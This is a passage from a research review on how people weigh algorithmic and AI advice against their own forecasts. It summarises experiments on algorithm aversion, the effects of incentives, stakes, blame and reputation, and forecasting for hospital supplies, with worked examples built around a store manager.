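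In this work, participants who had seen no results chose the algorithm more often than the human forecast, or were indifferent between them, though Logg and colleagues point out that later writers have often cited it as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from one of these experiments, two-thirds of their participants also preferred the model's forecasts to their own before seeing it make a mistake. The 2015 and 2019 results are compatible because Logg and colleagues measured reliance before people had any feedback.

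Whether a study measures choices or weights explains less of the conflict than it might seem to. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 75% chose the algorithm's, so comparing the two directly did not make people averse to it. Aversion after errors can also appear in weights. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which the weight on advice fell much more sharply after a bad round if the advice came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes found a similar pattern in financial forecasting.

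Participants in an experiment by Leffrang and colleagues managed flood protection for a city. They had to forecast a river's next high or low point, which decided how high they stacked sandbags. For each centimetre of error in either direction, they lost 50 tokens, worth about a third of a penny. In each of ten rounds, they forecast the level, saw an algorithm's advice, forecast again and learned the true level. The advice in round 1 was badly wrong, and anyone who copied it lost 9,000 tokens, or about 60 pence. The advice in all later rounds was good.

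After the bad round, the weight on the algorithm's advice changed about as much as the weight on the expert's. The estimated gap between the two changes was 0.01, but with only 87 people in the analysis, its 95% interval ran from about −0.26 to 0.28, which is wide enough to include either a strong aversion to the algorithm or a strong preference for it. Between rounds 2 and 10, the weight on the algorithm rose by about 0.3 more than the weight on the expert. This comparison uses only two rounds and 76 people, so it is better evidence that people can regain confidence in an algorithm than of how fast they do so.

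Two features of the flood task may have reduced the effect of the error. Participants saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods next to each forecast, so they could tell that the first miss was unusual. The miss also came before they had learned to expect good advice. *Algorithm aversion?* (2022), a study of demand forecasts, suggests that Prahl and Van Swol's participants may have reacted to a sudden break in good performance rather than to bad advice itself.

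The task in *Algorithm aversion?* (2022) closely resembles the store manager's. The researchers showed 389 people at a German university the daily demand for a product over 14 weeks and asked them to forecast the next week. Participants then received advice from a "colleague" or an "algorithm", revised their forecasts and learned how far off they and the adviser had been. They did this for two countries, and their initial forecasts missed by about 11% on average. The table shows the average weight they gave the advice before and after they saw the adviser's first result.

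| Average error of the advice | Colleague, before | Colleague, after | Algorithm, before | Algorithm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 10.7% | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 15.1% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Participants lost confidence in the colleague but not in the algorithm when the adviser was about as accurate as they were. Dietvorst and colleagues' results would predict the reverse, especially since participants had expected smaller errors from the algorithm. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between the two changes in confidence was only just significant and a test across all three levels of accuracy found no reliable effect of the adviser's label. Everyone who finished could win a €50 voucher in a raffle, so participants had no financial reason to be accurate.

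Participants also gave the best advice too little weight. Their own forecasts missed by 11% and the advice missed by 5.4%, so if the errors were uncorrelated, the ideal weight on the advice would have been about 0.8. Participants gave it about 0.4, even after seeing how accurate it had been.

People can react to bad advice without seeing any outcome if the advice looks implausible. In the third experiment by Bogert and colleagues, half of the advice gave twice the true number of people. Participants gave this advice less weight than correct advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm, a difference of only about 0.035.

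An early decision to ignore an algorithm can become a habit over many rounds. Gill and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors for money, in sets of 50 rounds, with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. People often ignored its advice after early errors and relied on it more after early successes. Those who rejected the advice in one round tended to reject it again, even though everyone could see what the other choice would have earned. Those who accepted it reacted to how it turned out. If a store introduces new software during an unusual month, some managers may ignore it for longer than the errors last. However, predicting opponents who change their behaviour is a different problem from predicting demand on the wards, and the experiment cannot show how long such a habit would last there.

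### Telling good advice from bad

Tse and colleagues asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast stock prices 30 days ahead from charts of the previous year. They gave the students a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9%, or a poor one, with an average error of 18.4%, and told them its average error. In one task, the students chose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. In another, they could revise their forecast freely. They could earn up to 1,200 yen and lost 60 yen for each percentage point of error in one randomly chosen forecast.

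Some students went straight to these tasks. Others first made ten practice forecasts and learned their average error, and some of these students also saw the algorithm's errors on the same stocks. The table shows how often students chose the algorithm and the average weight they gave its advice when they could revise freely.

| What students saw in practice | Good algorithm, share chosen | Good algorithm, weight | Poor algorithm, share chosen | Poor algorithm, weight |
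|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 62% | 0.52 | 48% | 0.47 |
| Own errors | 48% | 0.44 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Own errors and the algorithm's | 55% | 0.48 | 28% | 0.17 |

Without practice, students who could revise freely moved about halfway towards the algorithm's forecast, whether the algorithm was good or poor (0.52 and 0.47, not a significant difference). They could not have known that their own forecasts would be off by only about 8%, and an algorithm with an error of 18.4% might be useful to someone who expects to be off by 30%. On average, students in both groups guessed that they were slightly less accurate than the algorithm. When students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's, they chose the good algorithm more often than the poor one.

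Practice helped students tell the algorithms apart, but it also made them rely less on the good one. The share who chose it fell from 62% to 48% once they knew their own errors, even though those errors showed that it forecast better than they did. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. When students could revise freely, their reliance fell similarly, from 0.52 to 0.44, but that fall could be due to chance.

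The students kept using the poor algorithm after learning that they forecast better than it did, and this made their forecasts worse. Among those who had seen only their own errors, the average error in the choice task rose from 6.6% before the advice to 7.8% after it. Their forecasts also got worse when they could revise freely. Tse and colleagues conclude that, at least in some fields, relying too much on algorithms deserves as much concern as avoiding them.

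But a weight of 0.17 on poor advice could be reasonable. If we treat the average errors, 8.1% for the students and 18.4% for the algorithm, as standard deviations and assume that the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, the benchmark weight is about 0.16. The weak point is the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated, because a student and an algorithm that study the same price history will both miss the news that moves the stock next month. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, the benchmark weight is zero, and any weight on the poor algorithm is too much. The students had seen how large the errors were, but nobody had told them how often both forecasts would be wrong together.

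In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case in which people talked to their adviser. They asked students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half of the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's answer.

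In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an assistant. In the final conversations, they changed their answers 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half of the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students never learned the correct answers, and the rates were 90%, 88% and 89%. These students rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right, but they followed its final advice about as often.

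These rates are so high partly because the final question was the one each student had felt least sure about. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students changed their answer when the assistant had a perfect record, and 21% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who saw only a line of text naming the supposedly correct answer, 17% changed theirs, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

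The researchers also compared the AI with human advisers, who had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. Across all rounds, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. In the final round, a perfect record made the AI much more persuasive than a mixed one (90% compared with 55%), but made little difference for humans (51% compared with 45%). Nobody told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human, so the study did not test the effect of those labels. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones. Its advantage may have come from better arguments as well as from any belief that machines are reliable.

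The questions had only two possible answers, and the students received course credit however they answered, so the percentages are of little use for predicting how far a manager would move from 80 towards 120. The effect of feedback is more relevant, because a store manager learns each week how many sets the wards used and can compare that number with both forecasts. Someone who forecasts house prices ten years ahead must wait years to make that comparison, and may keep following poor advice as long as it sounds convincing.

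Bad advice can also mislead people who have money at stake. In an experiment by the University of Bayreuth (2026), people chose a savings plan and earned more for better decisions. Some decided alone, and others got advice from an AI chatbot, a bank's AI chatbot or a human financial adviser. Each choice had a right answer, because one provider was always the cheapest for a given level of contribution. Correct advice from an AI helped people considerably, but biased advice could steer them strongly towards a worse plan.

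### Practice and professional experience

Experience with the task and experience with the algorithm can have opposite effects on how much people rely on the algorithm's advice. In Tse and colleagues' study, students relied less on both algorithms after practising, while in Leffrang and colleagues' study, participants relied more on the algorithm after several rounds of good advice. A manager who has ordered supplies for 20 years but started using the software last week has a lot of experience with the task and almost none with the algorithm.

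Findings on familiarity with algorithms in general are mixed. Gill and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with algorithms relied more on algorithmic advice in rock-paper-scissors. In *Algorithm aversion?*, participants who were more used to algorithms in demand forecasting gave the algorithm slightly less weight at first. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who felt more certain they knew what an algorithm is took less advice of any kind. These studies measured different kinds of familiarity, and someone can know how an algorithm works without having used one to forecast demand.

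People also seem to need some experience with an algorithm before their trust in it affects how much they rely on it. In *Algorithm aversion?*, trust in the algorithm did not predict how much weight participants gave its advice until they had seen it perform, whereas participants who trusted the colleague more gave the colleague's advice more weight from the start.

The best-known evidence on professionals is Logg and colleagues' comparison of 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed a man's weight and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice from an algorithm or from other people. The online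 workers relied more on the algorithm's advice than on other people's, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the professionals were less accurate than the online workers with algorithmic advice.

The professionals' reluctance to use the algorithm's advice is weak evidence that expertise makes people reject algorithms, because they discounted human advice too. They were also older than the online workers and nearly all men. They averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 for how often they made forecasts at work. The finding that they were less accurate rests on three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions, which a government imposed two days before the deadline.

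## What changes when errors cost more

Suppose the cost to the hospital store of each infusion set too many or too few rises from €5 to €50. The manager has much more reason to forecast well, but the best way to combine the manager's forecast with the software's stays the same. So if people rely more or less on an algorithm when errors become expensive, the reason must be how hard they work, what they notice, how they feel about risk or who they expect to blame them.

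### Ten times the cost, the same benchmark weight

Let *e*ₚ be the person's error, *e*ₐ the algorithm's error, and *L* the cost of an error of a given size. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w* and every cost rises by a factor of *k*, the expected cost is

E[*k* · *L*((1 − *w*) · *e*ₚ + *w* · *e*ₐ)] = *k* · E[*L*((1 − *w*) · *e*ₚ + *w* · *e*ₐ)]

where E means the average over many weeks. The factor *k* does not depend on *w*, so the same weight gives the lowest cost whether *k* is 1 or 10. The critical ratio does not move either, since 80 / (80 + 20) equals 8 / (8 + 2).

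Using the wrong weight costs more as errors become more expensive. With the uncorrelated errors used earlier (standard deviations of 20 sets for the manager and 10 for the software), giving the software a weight of 0.3 instead of the benchmark 0.8 costs about €21 more a week when each set of error costs €5, and about €210 more when it costs €50.

The argument assumes that the manager is *risk-neutral*, caring only about the average cost. A cautious manager would still choose the same weight if errors are unbiased and normally distributed, because the weight with the smallest spread makes errors above any given size rarer. Caution matters more if the software is usually excellent but misses by 200 sets in one week each year. That week costs €100 at €0.50 a set but €10,000 at €50 a set, and a manager who could lose their job over the larger loss may prefer to stay closer to the first forecast.

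The argument also assumes that the accuracy of both forecasts is fixed. A manager who spends an extra hour on the ward lists might cut the standard deviation of the first forecast from 20 sets to 15, which would lower the benchmark weight from 0.8 to 0.69. The manager would then be right to rely somewhat less on the algorithm. Researchers who compare two cost levels therefore have to calculate a separate benchmark for each, using the first forecasts people made at that level.

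Effort can change reliance even if it doesn't change accuracy. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. If *P*ₐ is the AI's chance of being right and *P*ₚ the person's, the person should accept the AI's answer when

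*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₚ − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward and the penalty are both €5 and avoiding the effort is worth €2. The last term is then 0.2, so a person with an 80% chance of being right does better by accepting the answer of an AI with a 65% chance. If the reward and the penalty each rise to €50, the term shrinks to 0.02 and the person does better by doing the work. Higher stakes should therefore reduce reliance where accepting advice saves effort.

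The judge-advisor task is different because people have already made a forecast when they see the advice. Copying the advice saves them no effort, and the easiest response may be to keep their first forecast. Higher stakes could then increase reliance by giving people a reason to consider the advice.

Experimenters raise the stakes in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can change the pay contract, for example by replacing a fixed fee with pay for accuracy. They can keep the contract and change the size of the penalty, for example from one cent per set to ten. Or they can keep the pay the same and change the scenario, so that a mistake spoils a dinner in one version and kills a patient in another. Only a change in the size of the penalty matches the calculation above, and researchers have hardly tested it with algorithmic advice. Most compare pay for accuracy with no such pay. Under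 a fixed fee, *k* is zero, so participants earn the same whatever weight they give the advice.

### Paying people for accuracy

According to *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, two older studies found that financial incentives undermined the benefit of a decision aid, apparently because they encouraged people to put effort into their own answers instead of relying on the aid. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) studied when people use a decision rule in a task with uncertain outcomes, and Ashton (1990) studied how incentives, feedback and justification affect accounting decisions.

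This could happen with a visibly imperfect rule, such as one that sorts cases into two groups and is right 70% of the time. Someone who always follows it must accept 30 mistakes in 100 cases, and someone with money at stake may try to find and correct them. If that person overrules the rule in 20 cases but can't tell when it is wrong, on average 6 of those changes will be right and 14 wrong, and the number of correct answers will fall from 70 to 62.

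Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, found the opposite. Almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb listings in Vienna. A third worked alone. The others made an estimate, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise their own. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

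Paying participants for accuracy raised the weight they gave the algorithm's advice by 0.14 on the first listing and by 0.09 on later ones. Tournament pay raised it by 0.05 on the first listing, which could be chance, and by 0.06 to 0.07 after that. Relying more on the algorithm was the right response, because its estimates were far better than the participants'. In a regression of true prices on both estimates, the algorithm's had a coefficient of about 0.85 and the participant's first estimate about 0.05, so the benchmark weight on the algorithm's advice is above 0.9.

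The increase did not reliably make the final estimates more accurate. An early summary of the experiment reported that incentives improved performance, but the later analysis found no clear gain from performance pay. Tournament pay reduced errors on the second to fifth listings but not on the last five. Seeing the algorithm's estimate reduced errors on those early listings by more than five times as much as tournament pay. The researchers suspect that large differences between people, both in their first estimates and in the weight they gave the advice, hid a modest benefit. In a simulation where everyone gave the advice their group's average weight, performance pay did reduce the error.

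Among people who received advice, performance pay added about six seconds per listing to the first estimate and less than one second to the revision. Among those given ordinary algorithmic advice, the extra time did not measurably improve first estimates. Participants paid for performance also said they had used the algorithm more, but their ratings of its credibility were not reliably higher.

Participants in the Vienna price task worked harder on their own answers, to little effect, and still moved further towards the algorithm's. One possible explanation for the older findings is that people who work harder become attached to their own answers, but this result suggests that unproductive effort doesn't always stop people from taking good advice.

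Competition does not explain the difference well, because tournament pay also increased reliance here, though perhaps by less than performance pay. Competition might be expected to reduce reliance, since contestants who all copy one algorithm will tie, and anyone who wants the prize may have to depart from it. Overconfidence does not explain the difference well either. Performance pay raised the weight on advice by 0.08 among people the researchers classed as overconfident and by 0.15 among the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. It also raised the weight among people familiar with the task.

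The order of the steps may matter more. People who have a rule from the start can work on the case instead of using it, whereas in a judge-advisor task they do the work before they receive the advice. People can also move their estimate part of the way towards a suggested price, but they must either follow or reject a rule that sorts cases into groups. And the older studies took place more than 30 years earlier, when fewer people had experience with algorithms. No experiment has separated these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

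Greiner and colleagues also told some participants that the algorithm's advice included the expertise of five people who knew the Viennese market. Under fixed pay, this description raised the weight participants gave the advice on the first listing by 0.09, but it made little difference to people paid for performance. If a hospital compares two descriptions of its software in an unpaid trial, the one that works better may have no effect on a manager with a bonus at stake.

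### Graver stories and threatened losses

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) varied the scenario but kept the payments the same in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide its service. The algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. A draw from a pack of cards determined whether the service succeeded. Each student received €2 for taking part and another €4 if it did.

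Each student saw one of six businesses. Three involved potentially serious harm: driving passengers, reading medical scans and assessing criminal cases. The others were a dating service, a recipe service and weather forecasting. Choosing the experts cost €0.40 on average in every case. Even so, only 51% of the students who saw a business with potentially serious harm chose the algorithm, compared with 71% of the other students.

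The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought people would consider important decisions more carefully and notice that 70% is more than 60%. The result suggests that a story with serious consequences can lead people to choose a human over an algorithm even when they know the odds. With about 70 students in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 percentage points.

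The stories also differed in more than gravity. Passengers and defendants may seem to deserve a human's attention more than recipes do, whatever the success rate. The students rated the recipe service 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness, not far below the 8.7 they gave the criminal cases, so the stories did not clearly separate grave decisions from trivial ones. Earlier studies that changed only the story had conflicting results. Filiz and colleagues describe one by Castelo and colleagues in which distrust of algorithms varied with the context, and one by Renier and colleagues in which the size of the harm made no difference. Neither study paid people for performance or made it clear that the algorithm was the better choice.

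A store manager's situation also differs from the one Filiz and colleagues studied, because the manager chooses how far to move from their own forecast rather than choosing between an algorithm and other people who were experts. Reluctance to hand a patient's care to a machine may also have little effect on a count of infusion sets.

The threat of losing money had a similar effect in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, a working paper by Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024). They gave 200 students a tedious coding task of 50 rounds. Half earned €5, paid as a banknote, and then faced an investment that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and faced an investment that could bring them €3 more. Each student chose between a robo-adviser with a 70% chance of the better result and a human expert with a 60% chance.

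Participants in both groups would end up with either €2 or €5. In each group, choosing the algorithm was worth €4.10 on average and choosing the expert was worth €3.80. Yet 23% of those who could lose money chose the expert, compared with 9% of those who could gain it.

*Loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, cannot explain this result by itself. Bizer and colleagues cite an estimate that losses count for about twice as much as gains. If so, cutting the chance of losing €3 by ten percentage points should feel about twice as valuable as raising the chance of winning €3 by the same amount, and more people should have chosen the algorithm when they could lose money. The researchers suggest instead that a possible loss makes the decision seem more serious, and that people turn to humans for serious decisions. They did not measure how serious the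 decision seemed, so this is a guess. They also report that, in a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, the prospect of gains or losses did not change people's trust in a computer's recommendations.

The finding implies that experimenters may measure less reliance on the algorithm if they give participants €20 upfront and deduct money for errors than if they pay a bonus that shrinks with each error, even though participants can earn the same amounts either way.

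### What people pay for advice

The most a person should pay for advice rises in proportion to the cost of errors, but the weight they should give it does not change. When each set of error costs €5 and the manager uses the benchmark weight, the software's forecast cuts the expected weekly cost from €80 to €36, so it is worth up to €44 a week. At €0.50 a set, it is worth only €4.40. A subscription of €10 a week would therefore be worth buying at the higher error cost but not at the lower one. Once the manager has bought the forecast, its price should not affect how closely they follow it.

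*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities. Participants looked at a year of prices for ten stocks and forecast each stock's price 30 days later. They then named the most they would pay for advice, and a random draw set the price of the advice. Those who bought it saw it before making their final forecast. Each participant could buy from only one source: an algorithm, professional analysts or other students.

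A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced that by one point, down to zero. Advice that cut a person's average error from 8% to 6% was therefore worth two points at most, whoever supplied it. Participants could offer up to ten points for the advice.

Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice and relied on it as heavily as on the analysts', although the algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three. The improvement in their forecasts earned them less than they had paid for the advice. Those who bought advice from the other sources also overpaid, but by less.

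Hanaki and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people had overpaid because the algorithm was described impressively or because they had too little feedback to learn from. They varied the description and frequently told participants how good the advice was and how much they had gained after paying for it. Detailed descriptions did not significantly raise the offers, and participants still overpaid. They changed their offers mainly in response to whether their forecasts had improved, and gave less weight to whether the improvement was worth the price.

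A hospital could make the same mistake. If new software cuts managers' average error by two sets, they may well ask for it again next year, even if this saves €10 a week and the licence costs €40. Their request would show that the advice helps, but not that it pays for itself. The experiment does not show how higher error costs would change the offers or the weights, because everyone faced the same scoring rule.

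### Two experiments outside forecasting

When accepting an AI's answer saves work, financial stakes can reduce people's reliance on the AI. In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or identify the object themselves.

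One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the case themselves. A third earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had solved the case themselves when the AI had low confidence. The most anyone could earn was the same in each group. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer.

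| Pay | All photographs | AI better than people | People better than AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 73% | 22% |
| Bonus for every case solved alone | 13% | 30% | 15% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 52% | 13% |

Both bonuses reduced overreliance where people were better than the AI, but they reduced reliance more where the AI was better. The bonuses therefore made people less selective, as measured by how much more often they accepted the AI's answer when it was better than when they were. This gap was 51 percentage points without a bonus, 39 with the targeted bonus and 14 with the general one.

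The measure of reliance is flawed, though, because people learned to earn the bonus for working independently while still following the AI. Some chose to solve a case themselves and then entered the AI's answer, at a rate of 45% with the general bonus and 17% without one. This may explain why accuracy rose where the AI was better, from 81% to 84% with the general bonus and 87% with the targeted one, even though recorded reliance fell.

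Where people were better than the AI, accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the targeted bonus and fell slightly with the general one. Overall, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point either way. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, in an analysis that gives more weight to participants with more precise results. But the differences are small compared with the variation between people, and with 60 participants in each group they could easily have arisen by chance. The evidence that recorded reliance fell is much stronger. People with the targeted bonus also completed fewer photographs in the five minutes, about 24 compared with 25 in the group without a bonus, so their small gain in accuracy did not give them more correct answers.

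In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of charging people for wrong answers. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could reply "I don't know" to any of them. The researchers picked questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. When money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing.

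The table gives results from an experiment with 843 people. Those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payment rule beside every question.

| | No stakes | 10 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Correct answers, with AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Correct answers, without AI | 28% | 27% |
| "I don't know", with AI available | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", without AI | 32% | 41% |

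Financial stakes made people ask for the bad advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still asked about three-quarters of the time. The stakes did not restore their willingness to admit ignorance. At the stated rates, people with access to the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, and people without it lost about half a cent. In another experiment, which displayed the advice automatically, the stakes again raised accuracy, from 7% to 14%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without the AI.

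Larger stakes might not solve the problem. If people gain as much for a right answer as they lose for a wrong one, they should answer whenever they think their chance of being right is above 50%, whether the amount is 10 cents or $10. In an earlier experiment in the series, people with AI available and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. If they took that figure to be their chance of being right, it made sense to answer, and their mistake was believing the advice. Larger stakes can motivate people to check a belief, but people also need evidence to correct it. Marcoccia and colleagues gave no such feedback during the task, and they say the effect of larger stakes is unknown.

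### Large errors, blame and reputation

Outside the laboratory, the hospital's error cost reaches the manager only through feelings, pay and other people's opinions. Each can distort it.

Higher stakes may not reduce aversion to algorithms if, as Dietvorst proposed, people become less sensitive to an error as it grows. Suppose a manager expects to be exactly right in six weeks out of ten and off by 40 sets in the other four, while the software is always off by 10. At €5 a set, the manager's errors cost €80 a week on average and the software's cost €50. But if a loss feels only as bad as the square root of the money, the manager's errors cause an average of 5.7 units of displeasure and the software's cause 7.1, so the manager will reject the software. At €50 a set, the two figures rise to 17.9 and 22.4, but their ranking stays the same, so higher stakes would not cure this kind of aversion.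 They could even make it worse if feelings levelled off completely above some large sum, because more of the manager's errors would feel equally bad.

Blame can have the opposite effect on reliance. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra loss when a mistake follows a departure from the algorithm's recommendation. An audit, a complaint or the person's own regret could cause it. Suppose an unnecessary emergency order costs *c*₁, failing to place a necessary one costs *c*₂, and the extra loss for having ignored a recommendation to order is Δ. The manager will place the recommended order when the chance of a shortage is above

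*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

With costs of €100 and €400 and no blame, the threshold is 20%. If blame feels as bad as losing €500, it falls to 10%. A manager who has private information about a ward closure and puts the chance of a shortage at 15% will then place the order anyway. Ordering costs the hospital €85 on average, compared with €60 for not ordering.

The effect of higher error costs now depends on whether the blame rises with them. If both costs rise tenfold and the blame stays at €500, the threshold returns to about 18%, and the manager uses the information about the closure. If the blame also rises tenfold, the threshold stays at 10%. A hospital that investigates only the expensive mistakes made against the software's advice may therefore discourage managers most from overriding the software when a correction would be most valuable.

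How much people rely on a forecast also depends on what their supervisor holds them accountable for. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to follow automated advice into error. People have a reason to check a recommendation if they are accountable for the result, but being blamed for departing from it gives them a reason to stop. McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory but no experiment, so the size of the effect in a real workplace is an open question.

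Concern for reputation can make people reject good advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who knows whether they are skilled and a boss who does not. Skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm and unskilled ones forecast worse, so the firm would like only skilled workers to override it. That arrangement cannot last, because any override would then be proof of skill, and unskilled workers would start overriding too.

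Suppose the outcome has two possible values, and the algorithm is right 80% of the time, a skilled worker 90% and an unskilled one 60%. When they disagree with the algorithm, skilled workers are right 69% of the time and unskilled workers 27%. Unskilled workers know that overriding the algorithm will probably be a mistake, but always agreeing with it would suggest that the firm doesn't need them. In Weitzner's model they therefore override it some of the time. They do so more often when the algorithm is less accurate, partly because skilled workers then disagree with it more often, which makes disagreement look like a stronger sign of skill.

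The worker in this model cares only about the boss's opinion. If the hospital's error costs rise but the manager's pay and prospects do not depend on them, the manager's behaviour will not change. A researcher could mistake this behaviour for overconfidence or distrust, although the worker knows that the algorithm is better. Private forecasts could help to tell these explanations apart, since a manager who overrides the algorithm only when the boss can see it is probably protecting a reputation.

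### More reliance, less reliance or better judgment

In the experiments, higher stakes led people to rely more or less on algorithms, depending on what the experimenter changed and on what people would have done without the change.

| What changed | Evidence | Reliance | Telling good advice from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accuracy instead of a fixed fee, after a first estimate | Greiner and colleagues | Rose | Not tested, as the advice was consistently good |
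| A gain or loss for each answer instead of none | Marcoccia and colleagues | Fell | Not tested, as nearly all the advice was wrong |
| A bonus for working alone | Holstein and colleagues | Fell | Worse by recorded choices, but gaming obscures the result |
| A possible loss instead of an equal gain | Bizer and colleagues | Fell | Not tested, but more people rejected the better option |
| A graver story with the same pay | Filiz and colleagues | Fell | Not tested, but more people rejected the better option |
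| A larger penalty under the same contract | None of these experiments | Unknown | Unknown |

Taken together, the results on prices and films are only weak evidence that paying people for accuracy improves their judgment. Paid participants did move towards good advice on prices and away from bad advice on films, but the tasks were very different. The price estimators had to form their own view first, while the film participants could ask the AI straight away. Payment may have made both groups less likely to take the easy option, which was to keep their own number when estimating prices and to copy the AI's answer in the film task.

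Experiments that vary the quality of the advice are more informative. Marcoccia and colleagues describe a series in which Shaw and Nave secretly changed how accurate an AI was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate this pattern. This is evidence that financial incentives alone are not enough for people to learn which advice to trust.

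The store could be worse off if the manager relies more on advice regardless of its quality. Suppose a bonus raises the manager's weight on advice from 0.40 to 0.49, about the size of the effect on most of the Viennese listings. At €5 a set, this saves about €5 a week with good software, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 sets, but costs about €8 a week with poor software, whose errors have a standard deviation of 40. If the manager cannot tell good software from poor, the bonus will pay for itself only if the hospital has bought good software.

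## Evidence from hospital supply, retail and other operations

In the experiments on financial stakes, researchers mostly paid students and online workers small sums for each answer. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers paid hospital staff to forecast consumables, medicines, blood, vaccines or protective equipment with an algorithm's advice. Conclusions about the store manager therefore rest on evidence from other settings, mainly the sales records of drug companies and retailers. Most researchers who use these records measure forecast accuracy, and only a few measure financial results.

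### What hospitals have tested

Two healthcare experiments are fairly close to this topic. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues asked clinicians to judge written descriptions of patients. The clinicians gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from another clinician. This is algorithm appreciation among professionals, but they were making prognoses, not ordering stock. For the experiment in *Doctor’s Orders*, researchers built an algorithm that finds cheaper replacements for common operating-room supplies such as gauze. They worked with the University of Utah Health Care and Duke Health to find the best way to persuade doctors to accept the replacements. However, the doctors choose between products and do not forecast how many they will need.

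Research on forecasting for hospitals usually compares models with each other and leaves people out. *Comparative performance of multiple predictive models constructed for budesonide nebulized formulation requirements* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four years of records from a children's hospital in Foshan, China. The hospital buys budesonide, an inhaled steroid, through a national bulk-purchasing programme. Hospitals in the programme forecast a year's use in advance, and the confirmed forecast sets the volume they contract to buy. A hospital that forecasts 10% too much and has to take the full amount will end the year with more than a month's spare supply, some of which may expire. If it forecasts too little, it may run out.

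Most hospitals in the programme scale the previous year's purchases up or down. In Foshan, forecasts that repeated the previous year's monthly figures missed actual use in 2025 by 22% on average, while the best model missed by 12%. The 12% probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Chen and colleagues identified the best model by its 2025 results. When the same model was trained only on data from 2022 and 2023, it missed use in 2024 by 124%, compared with 32% for repeating the previous year. A pharmacist who had seen its forecasts for 2024 would have had good reason to ignore it in 2025, even though it was the most accurate model that year.

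The forecast can also affect the demand it predicts. Chen and colleagues warn that a hospital that sets its purchase target too high may prescribe inappropriately to reach it. The forecast will then look accurate, even though some patients received a drug they did not need. A researcher who judged a pharmacist's override by comparing it with actual use would miss this harm.

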